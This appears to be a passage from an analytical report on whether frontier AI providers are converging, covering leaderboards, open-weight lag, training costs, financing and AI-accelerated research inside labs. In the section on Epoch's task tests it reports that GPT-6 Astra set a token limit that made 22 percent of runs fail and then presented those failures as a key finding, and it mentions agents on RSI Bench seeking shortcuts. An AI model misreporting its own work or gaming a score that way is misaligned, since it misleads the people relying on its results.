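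Raman and colleagues don't claim that competition on leaderboards caused any of this. Competition and the models developed together, and Raman and colleagues can't separate the two. Cheaper chips or shared research methods could have narrowed the gaps even if no developer had looked at a leaderboard. The researchers also note that OpenRouter covers only part of the market, that software chooses the model for some of its traffic, and that different ratings don't necessarily mean different results in users' work.

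### How far behind are open-weight models?

Many of the newcomers near the top release their weights, so the lag of open-weight models helps show whether providers are converging. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a four-month lag and an average gap of 8 ECI points in the first months of 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated three months and 7 points. The increase is slight evidence of divergence, but it is small enough to be noise.

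Edwards and Emberson compare their 8-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Converting the 8-point gap into time this way gives twice the lag that Epoch measured directly.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts, for each open model, the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same tests over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. The lag is therefore lowest on release day. If a new leading open model came out every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 109 days, close to Epoch's four months.

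Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within a week of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The release did not change Kimi's lag, which is measured from the date a closed model first reached Kimi's score, but it widened the gap in scores. By December 3, Fable 5.2 had 368 points on this index and Kimi had 337.

The three-month figure also depends on one Chinese company. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same day. A customer that can't use Chinese models, perhaps because of government rules, faces a lag of about six months.

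Raschka's numbers don't show a steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Raschka measures each gap from whichever closed model first reached the open model's score. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that catch-up times were halving, but they timed only the first closed model of each period, so the two results are compatible.

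Open models trail further in some fields than in others. On Epoch's cybersecurity version of the ECI, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October. Mantell and Stewart put this six to seven months behind the closed models, because OpenAI's models had passed that level between March and April. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks and found GLM-5.2 about level with closed models from four months earlier. Across AISI's tests the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Open models have therefore been catching up with closed models on AISI's cybersecurity tests while gaining no ground on Epoch's general index.

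Public tests probably overstate how well open models perform. Any developer can tune a model to published questions, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same factor applied to Epoch's four-month lag, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

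The private tests may be biased in the opposite direction. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through an outside host that promises not to store data. If the host runs the model badly, the model looks worse than it is, and a customer who used the developer's own service would see a smaller gap.

### Do the indices hide differences?

Epoch has tested models on its own staff's work, which provides a check on its index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October, Epoch gave 11 of these tasks to six models. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task. Graders checked the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet.

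GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met an average of 65 percent of the requirements. They may have met the easier ones, so this doesn't mean they could do 65 percent of the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

A month later, the two companies' newer models were no longer level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. OpenAI's model had gained about five points on the index since October but, if the tasks and grading stayed the same, had not improved at Epoch's own work.

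If the 11 tasks count equally, a single one can move the average by nine points at most, so one unlucky task can't explain a 17-point difference. But the tasks are a small sample of one organisation's work, and the graders were partly looking for Epoch's own style.

The order reverses on a harder test with more tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* on 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4 percent. If all tasks count equally, OpenAI's lead is about six tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Google's larger deficit is harder to attribute to chance. Gemini 4 Neon, third on the Intelligence Index, scored 10.1 percent on GDPx, just over half of Astra's score.

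The Remote Labor Index also shows wide differences. It tests models on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a model's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 15.8 percent of projects and GPT-5.5 in 6.3 percent. Claude Fable 5 therefore succeeded two and a half times as often, although the two models' ECI scores were only about three points apart.

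Even within the ECI, different models lead on different components. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score ever recorded in mathematics, at 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Together with the other tests, this suggests that the leaders tie on general indices largely because their strengths and weaknesses cancel out. That favours the oligopoly case and weakens the inference that models with similar index scores are interchangeable.

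### Why measured gaps can shrink by themselves

Epoch AI finds that models tend to max out a test within one to three years. To see how this affects score gaps, suppose, purely for illustration, that a leader is always 5 ECI points ahead of its rival. Suppose also that a model with an ECI of 150 scores 50 percent on a test, and that each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.35.

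| ECI of rival and leader | Rival's test score | Leader's test score | Gap on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 and 150 | 18% | 50% | 32 points |
| 155 and 160 | 82% | 95% | 13 points |
| 165 and 170 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 0.9 points |

When two models both score near the maximum on a test, they appear to have converged even if the leader is as far ahead as ever. Many well-known tests have reached this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. OpenAI can no longer pull away on these tests, though rivals can still catch up.

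In an example from Epoch, several frontier models win more than 90 percent of their runs of the video game *Slay the Spire* at its basic difficulty. Mantell and Stewart report that at the highest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20 percent and GPT-6 Astra 17 percent, while the other models they tested win almost none. A buyer who saw only the results at the basic difficulty would think the models were about equally good.

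Ratings based on votes have no maximum, but they have a similar problem. Suppose two models answer 80 percent of requests equally well, so voters pick at random, and the better model always wins the other 20 percent. It then wins 60 percent of all comparisons, a lead of about 70 rating points. If both models improve until they differ on only 10 percent of requests, the lead falls to about 35 points, even though the better model still wins every request hard enough to separate them. Some of the narrowing that Raman and colleagues found on LM Arena could have arisen this way, although one of their eight categories consists of hard requests.

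Voters may also reward a pleasant manner. Kan and colleagues consider GPT-6.2 Astra more capable than Gemini 4 Neon but very unpleasant to work with, and they think this is why many people online preferred Neon. A pleasant manner is a real advantage for a customer who talks to a model all day, but it is weak evidence of which model can solve a harder problem. Developers and others can also manipulate the votes. Raman and colleagues cite research on rigged voting and on developers that gain from choosing strategically which models to enter.

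Refusals cause a different kind of error. Safety filters stop some of the strongest models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity and biology, and GDPx counts these refusals as failures. Kan and colleagues suspect that Neon came first in biology mainly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more often. They publish a second ranking without the affected fields and consider either version defensible. The ranking that counts refusals is more useful to a biologist who needs an answer, while the one without those fields is better for judging which company can build the most capable model.

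Finally, public rankings leave out models that providers have not released to everyone. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* recounts that Anthropic let a limited group use Claude Mythos Preview from early April 2026. The public got Fable 5 only in June. If the preview was already about as good as Fable 5, then Amazon's Ergo, which matched Fable 5 in December, was nearly eight months behind Anthropic rather than six. Among the leaders, the error could go either way, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may each have a better model than they sell, and a tie among their public models doesn't show whose unreleased model is best.

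## Whether the frontier keeps getting more expensive

How many providers can stay near the frontier depends on how fast it advances and how much it costs to keep up. If progress slows, followers can narrow the gap. If the yearly cost grows faster than customers' spending, fewer companies can recover it.

### Progress has not slowed

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by about 6 points a year. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks that models can complete, a rise of 14 points a year means that length grows about sevenfold each year.

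Thirteen reasoning models set records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. A straight line through their scores reaches about 167 in late October 2026 and 168 in early November. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place in October with 169, were close to this line. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, six points above the line and about five months before the line reaches that score.

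Part of that jump could come from a change Epoch AI made to its statistical method on November 4 (*Our latest work*). But Epoch's November 11 newsletter still listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, so the new method had not raised the previous record. One or two releases can't establish a faster trend, but they are evidence against a slowdown.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI capability. It fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, and checked which best predicted held-out results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to reasoning models. The evidence fits a single shift to a faster trend as well as it fits continuing acceleration.

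OpenAI's data suggest that progress in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has also sped up. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, so the result may not hold for other text, and the steeper trend covers less than a year.

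Anthropic answered with its own curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, included three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model is well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so the public frontier will probably move again once Anthropic releases this model or a successor.

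None of this refutes the scaling argument for convergence, which applies to a fixed training method. A loss that suddenly falls faster suggests that providers have found better methods or data, or sharply increased their compute.

### What a provider pays for

Steady progress can still cost more every year. A provider pays for the final training run, the experiments that lead up to it, staff, and the chips used to serve customers. Public discussion often focuses on the final training run, which may be the smallest of these costs.

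According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, wrote that many took far fewer and that people usually overestimate the number, 凤凰网 reported.

To convert operations into dollars, suppose in round numbers that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, which dozens of companies could afford.

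The disclosure does not rule out more expensive models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations, since the statement is only about "most" models.

Even so, the final training run is a small part of total spending. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $140 million run would be 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending.

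Epoch AI compiled a fuller breakdown of costs for 2025, taking Anthropic's from press reports and those of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, from the accounts they published before going public. The figures below for MiniMax and Zhipu are as reported by the graphics site Voronoi and cover only part of the year.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Zhipu, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
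| Research and training compute | $4.1 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion | $0.04 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Salaries and everything else | $2.9 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.31 billion |

Anthropic's column is less reliable than the others because it relies on projections the company made in December 2025, and because Epoch AI worked out the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40 percent.

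Five final runs at $140 million each would have used about a sixth of Anthropic's $4.1 billion. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, smaller models and failed runs. A newcomer that already knew which methods worked could avoid much of this spending, but a company trying to be first to find the next method could not.

The salaries row also includes marketing, offices and probably data purchases. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

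Unlike the other costs, spending on inference capacity grows with sales. Zhipu spent very little on it, and a developer that releases its weights can let other companies provide much of the capacity. Serving customers also takes less computing power than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much of this work.

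### Falling costs for a fixed target

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, though compute may still be the most important resource for research. Algorithmic progress here means anything, including better data, that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. If one method needs 10^26 operations to reach a certain score and a newer one needs 10^25, the efficiency gain is tenfold.

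*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the method combines the index with estimates of the compute behind each model, then statistically separates the improvement due to extra compute from the improvement due to better software.

At sixfold a year, matching a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $23 million in a year and $3.9 million in two. These figures cover only the training run and assume constant chip prices. They also depend heavily on the rate, which researchers know only roughly. The newsletter essay collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

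| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $140 million | $70 million | $35 million |
| Sixfold | $140 million | $23 million | $3.9 million |
| Tenfold | $140 million | $14 million | $1.4 million |
| Fiftyfold | $140 million | $2.8 million | $56,000 |

The estimates are so uncertain partly because companies rarely disclose their training compute, and partly because many studies assume that every developer has equally good software at a given date. The essay's author made this assumption in an earlier paper, and accepts a critic's point that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the published rate.

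The source of the gains matters to a follower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two multiply, the total gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is far below sixfold, but the experiment left out reinforcement learning and anything companies kept secret, and its largest runs used only 10^19 operations.

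Some improvements also help more when a developer has more compute, which favours the leader. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared an older design with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

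*Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded in 2024 that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had, the reverse of Kaplan's view. The two claims cover different years, and Kaplan can see data that outsiders lack. The contributions of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate, because the benefit of a method that only helps at large scale depends on both the idea and the chips.

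### Why a moving target costs more

A follower that wants to match today's best model can wait for the cost to fall. Waiting helps less if it wants to match whichever model is best at the time, because the leader also uses the new methods that lower costs and may buy more compute.

Suppose the leader's final training run costs $140 million today and that cost quadruples each year. In two years the leader's run would cost $2.24 billion, and a follower with equally good methods would have to spend about the same to match it. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, reproducing today's model would by then cost $3.9 million, so matching the leader would cost 576 times as much.

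If the leader's run stays at $140 million instead, a follower with the same methods also pays $140 million. The newsletter essay observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that recent experience has been closer to this case. The follower's difficulty is then knowledge, because with methods one year out of date it needs six times as much compute and has to pay $840 million for the same result.

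Why entry is expensive depends on whether progress comes from extra compute or better methods. If it comes from compute, a newcomer with enough money can reach the frontier by buying more. If it comes from better methods, the newcomer has to discover them, hire people who know them or learn them from rivals, and its costs depend on how well the leaders keep their secrets.

### From revenue to compute and back

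Providers can cover rising costs with rising revenue. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) call this the compute feedback loop, in which a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute to build an even better model.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. According to Josh You, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

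Combining the index with the efficiency estimate gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute improves ability. If sixfold efficiency gains account for all of the 14 points a year, and an efficiency gain raises the score as much as an equal increase in compute, then each doubling of compute adds about 5 points. If training compute also quadrupled each year, the two gains combined to a 24-fold increase, and each doubling adds about 3 points. A rival with the same methods and half the leader's training compute would therefore trail by about three to five months at the current pace, which is enough to lose first place but hardly enough to put the leader out of reach.

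Pejic, who expects only Anthropic and Google to remain in contention, goes further and argues that cash often "translates linearly to model quality". The arithmetic above doesn't support this, because each further gain of 3 to 5 points takes twice as much compute as the one before.

The loop would concentrate the market if providers could spend only what they earned, but investors often fund them before customers do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. This averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic, which had started far behind OpenAI in revenue, sold much more than OpenAI that quarter but spent less on compute. OpenAI's early lead in sales therefore did not shut Anthropic out.

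Anthropic has raised money on a similar scale. Pejic puts the proceeds of its share sale and a private placement at $107 billion. At the third quarter's rate of spending, this would pay for more than two and a half years of compute. If spending keeps quadrupling every year, the money would last a little over a year.

Borrowing adds to this. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy racks of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the racks, and the chipmaker Broadcom covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

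Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the largest portion that Broadcom backs and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The 2.75-point difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders it protects also get their money back first. Still, if a newcomer had to pay the higher rate on a $34.5 billion loan, it would owe about $950 million a year in extra interest.

Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Much of this debt dates from early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so lenders were willing to lend in expectation of growth. The evidence for Epoch AI's conclusion is weaker for companies without a large supplier that profits from their expansion and will guarantee their debts.

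Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has borrowed. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, the company said in a November 2 filing that it expected to spend over $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. That $448 billion averages a little over $100 billion a year. Another year of quadrupling would take compute spending from $40 billion to $160 billion, so these commitments imply slower growth unless Anthropic signs many more contracts.

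The same filing showed a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Nearly all of it must come from items outside Anthropic's ordinary operations, because the company's operating loss, which includes computing costs, was only $567 million. Computing costs therefore can't account for the net loss, though Rubio-Licht largely attributes it to them.

The loop can also run backwards. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use, without long contracts, but the company can't cancel most of its infrastructure deals. If a rival's model took many of those customers, Anthropic's revenue would fall quickly while it still had to pay for the infrastructure.

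### How many firms the current market can pay for

Current figures can replace the invented ones in the Cournot formula, where the number of firms is the square root of the ratio of customers' spending to each firm's fixed cost. Research and training took 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If the share is the same today, they take $24 billion of its current $40 billion a year in compute spending. Customers worldwide spend nearly $200 billion a year on generative AI, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. The square root of 200/24 is 2.9, so the market could support two firms that spend as much as Anthropic, and a third would almost break even. If only half of the compute spending goes to research and training, the result is 3.2, and the market could support three.

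Both results are probably too high for identical firms, since the $200 billion includes products other than foundation models and the fixed cost leaves out researchers' salaries. Differences between the models have the opposite effect, because they allow higher margins, which can support more firms. The calculation is too crude to distinguish two firms from four, but it gives no reason to expect a dozen providers at the frontier.

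Rising costs have not yet removed any of the leaders because customers' spending has grown about as fast as the cost of keeping up. This fits Sutton's theory, which predicts that firms spend more on quality as their market grows. The weaker providers will be in danger if their revenue growth slows, because they will still have to buy the compute they have committed to.

### What newcomers have built

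Several companies came fairly close to the frontier in mid-2026 while spending far less than Anthropic. The scores below are from Epoch AI, and the last column compares each model with the best public model at its release.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July | 157 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | August | 156 | 6 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | July | 154 | 9 |
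| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | June | 152 | 10 |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | July | 150 | 12 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | April | 143 | 19 |

The order has little to do with access to chips. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, owns the world's largest AI data centre, and Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of its capacity, according to Epoch AI. Yet Moonshot and Alibaba, which work under China's shortage of advanced chips, were ahead of xAI. Owning a great deal of compute clearly doesn't guarantee a lead, though the comparison doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because SpaceX may use much of its capacity for other purposes.

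Thinking Machines, an American start-up, is a cleaner test of whether a new company can enter the market. Its only entries in Epoch's table are its Inkling models, and the better of them matched GPT-5, which had led the index 11 months earlier. A new company can therefore reach a level that was recently the best in the world, but the leaders were 12 points ahead by the time Thinking Machines did so.

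Later releases repeat the pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the closed models when it came out in November. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind when it came out in December, although Amazon has far more money and chips than Moonshot. According to The Next Web, Mistral released Large 4 in October with a trillion parameters. Its size shows that a European company can still afford to train a large model. But size alone is weak evidence of ability, and Mistral's previous entry in the table was far behind the leading models.

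Zhipu's accounts are the best evidence of what it costs to stay close behind the frontier. At its early 2025 rate, the company spent about $360 million a year on research and training compute, roughly one eleventh of Anthropic's bill, and about $620 million a year in total. At the end of 2025, its GLM-4.7 was 6 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 behind the best model, which was OpenAI's. Six months later, GLM-5.2 was 10 points behind. So in 2025 a company could stay within about nine months of the frontier for well under $1 billion a year, though the cost has probably risen since.

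Followers are now raising larger sums. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, secured a $30 billion loan in September as its AI investments grew, according to a news item published with The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The same page reports that DeepSeek planned a major order of Huawei chips but that component shortages could delay it. Chip supply may therefore limit some followers before funding does.

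Close followers also earn much less than the leaders. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. On these figures, a company can operate near the frontier for hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while competing for first place costs tens of billions. A follower can sustain its position only if customers will pay for a model that is some months old, or if investors or parent companies have other reasons to fund it.

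## How much AI speeds up the next model

A provider can also pull ahead by getting more research out of the same chips and staff. All the leading providers use their own models for this, and some publish figures on how much of the work the models do. In 2026 Claude wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's new code and led about a quarter of its model research. Staff thought it made them four times as productive, and an outside evaluator thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, so they can all be right.

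### From code to progress

Suppose a provider's researchers spend half their time writing and testing code, and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and persuading colleagues. An AI model then takes over all the coding and does it ten times as fast. AI now writes 100 percent of the code, but a project that took 100 hours still takes 55, so the researchers are only 1.8 times as productive.

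Model improvement speeds up by even less. Research needs both people and chips for experiments, and the provider has no more chips than before. If research output grows with the square root of each input, a 1.8-fold rise in productivity increases output 1.35-fold. If better methods account for half of the improvement in models, and larger training runs for the other half, models improve only 1.17 times as fast as before.

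| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 100% |
| Share of research work done by AI | 50% |
| Researchers' productivity | 1.8 times |
| Research output with the same chips | 1.35 times |
| Speed at which models improve | 1.17 times |

Researchers dispute the assumptions behind the last two rows. If Jared Kaplan is right that better algorithms now account for most progress, the final figure would be closer to 1.35.

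### More code, and how much it is worth

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

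In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate large amounts of low-value code. *My picture of the present in AI* adds that AI-written code tends to be sloppier and less reliable, and that sometimes nobody fully understands how it works. These flaws do less harm in research than in a finished product, since experiments are often small and self-contained.

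Some of the extra code does work that people would never have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left the errors alone, so the fixes didn't save it four years of work.

### What it means for Claude to lead a task

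Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, offers a measure closer to research itself. It reports how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Claude led 26 percent of the work on new models in August, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues describe leading a task as completing it autonomously while people supervise only at a high level.

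The scale behind this figure comes from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. Such a list helps separate routine work from decisions, but it can't easily show how much each task matters. For example, choosing which project gets the chips may take an afternoon but determine what a hundred people do for months.

If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and Claude's part took no time, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller if people spend much of the saved time checking Claude's work.

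OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August, up from less than one before June. Agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output.

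OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since its records began in January 2025. But it had far more compute than in 2025, so agents may not explain the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

### How much more do researchers get done?

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier METR research found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

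There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic survey, on how staff used the company's models, and judged that it provided little evidence about risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Staff who answer these surveys also have to imagine doing their current job without tools they use all day.

People disagree about how much a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress, even if that figure is exact. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the one it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. It says a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, appears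 to put the figure at around eight.

To compare the three views, suppose that each 1 percent rise in productivity always speeds up progress by the same fraction of a percent.

| Productivity needed to double progress | Speed of progress if staff are four times as productive |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 times | 1.6 times |
| 40 times | 1.3 times |

Later evidence counts against the highest figure. By August, Anthropic's central estimate of its overall acceleration was just under twofold. Unless its staff had become about ten times more productive since March, either its conversion from staff productivity to overall acceleration was too pessimistic or much of the acceleration had other causes.

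### Can models choose the right experiments?

People who work in AI have long expected models to become good at coding before they could choose research ideas. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and doubted models' reasoning, originality and reliability. They were right that coding would come first, and there is now some evidence on ideas too.

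Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a small training program. This is the easier part of the work, in which people have already set the goal. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a gain in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original program was.

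Anthropic's agents also did well on the open problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But the agents could repeatedly check their score on this problem, and much research has no such score.

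We have less evidence on how well models choose experiments, but it suggests they are improving. In an Anthropic comparison at moments where a researcher had gone off course, the company's best model of April 2026 chose a better next step than the researcher 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for its best model of November 2025.

Chan and colleagues also cite research in which models were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work. In another project they cite, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference. Good judgement on a small problem also may not carry over to a decision about a large training run.

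A test released in December 2026 shows how much models still struggle with research. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, written by about 60 researchers. Each agent gets a working method and up to 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to improve it. A hidden test then scores the result, where zero means no improvement and 100 means the best score theoretically possible. For example, if the original method solves 11 percent of problems and the agent's version solves 74 percent, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 possible percentage points and scores 71.

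GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7 percent, the highest of 13 models, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4 percent. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on tasks in pre-training, the first stage of training. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that AI can't yet improve itself recursively.

RSI Bench measures how much of the gap between the original method and a perfect score a model closes, without comparing the model to human researchers. A perfect score may be unattainable, so closing 29.7 percent of the gap doesn't mean doing 29.7 percent of a researcher's job. Attempts that make the original method worse get negative scores, which may cancel out real improvements. The low scores on pre-training are still informative, because many people have already worked on those methods and easy improvements are harder to find.

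RSI Bench also tests only cheap experiments. At $2 an hour, 12 chip-hours cost $24. The earlier example of a 10^26-operation training run needed 69 million chip-hours, so a research team that makes a wrong decision before such a run can't quickly redo it.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on the overall speed of progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

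Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

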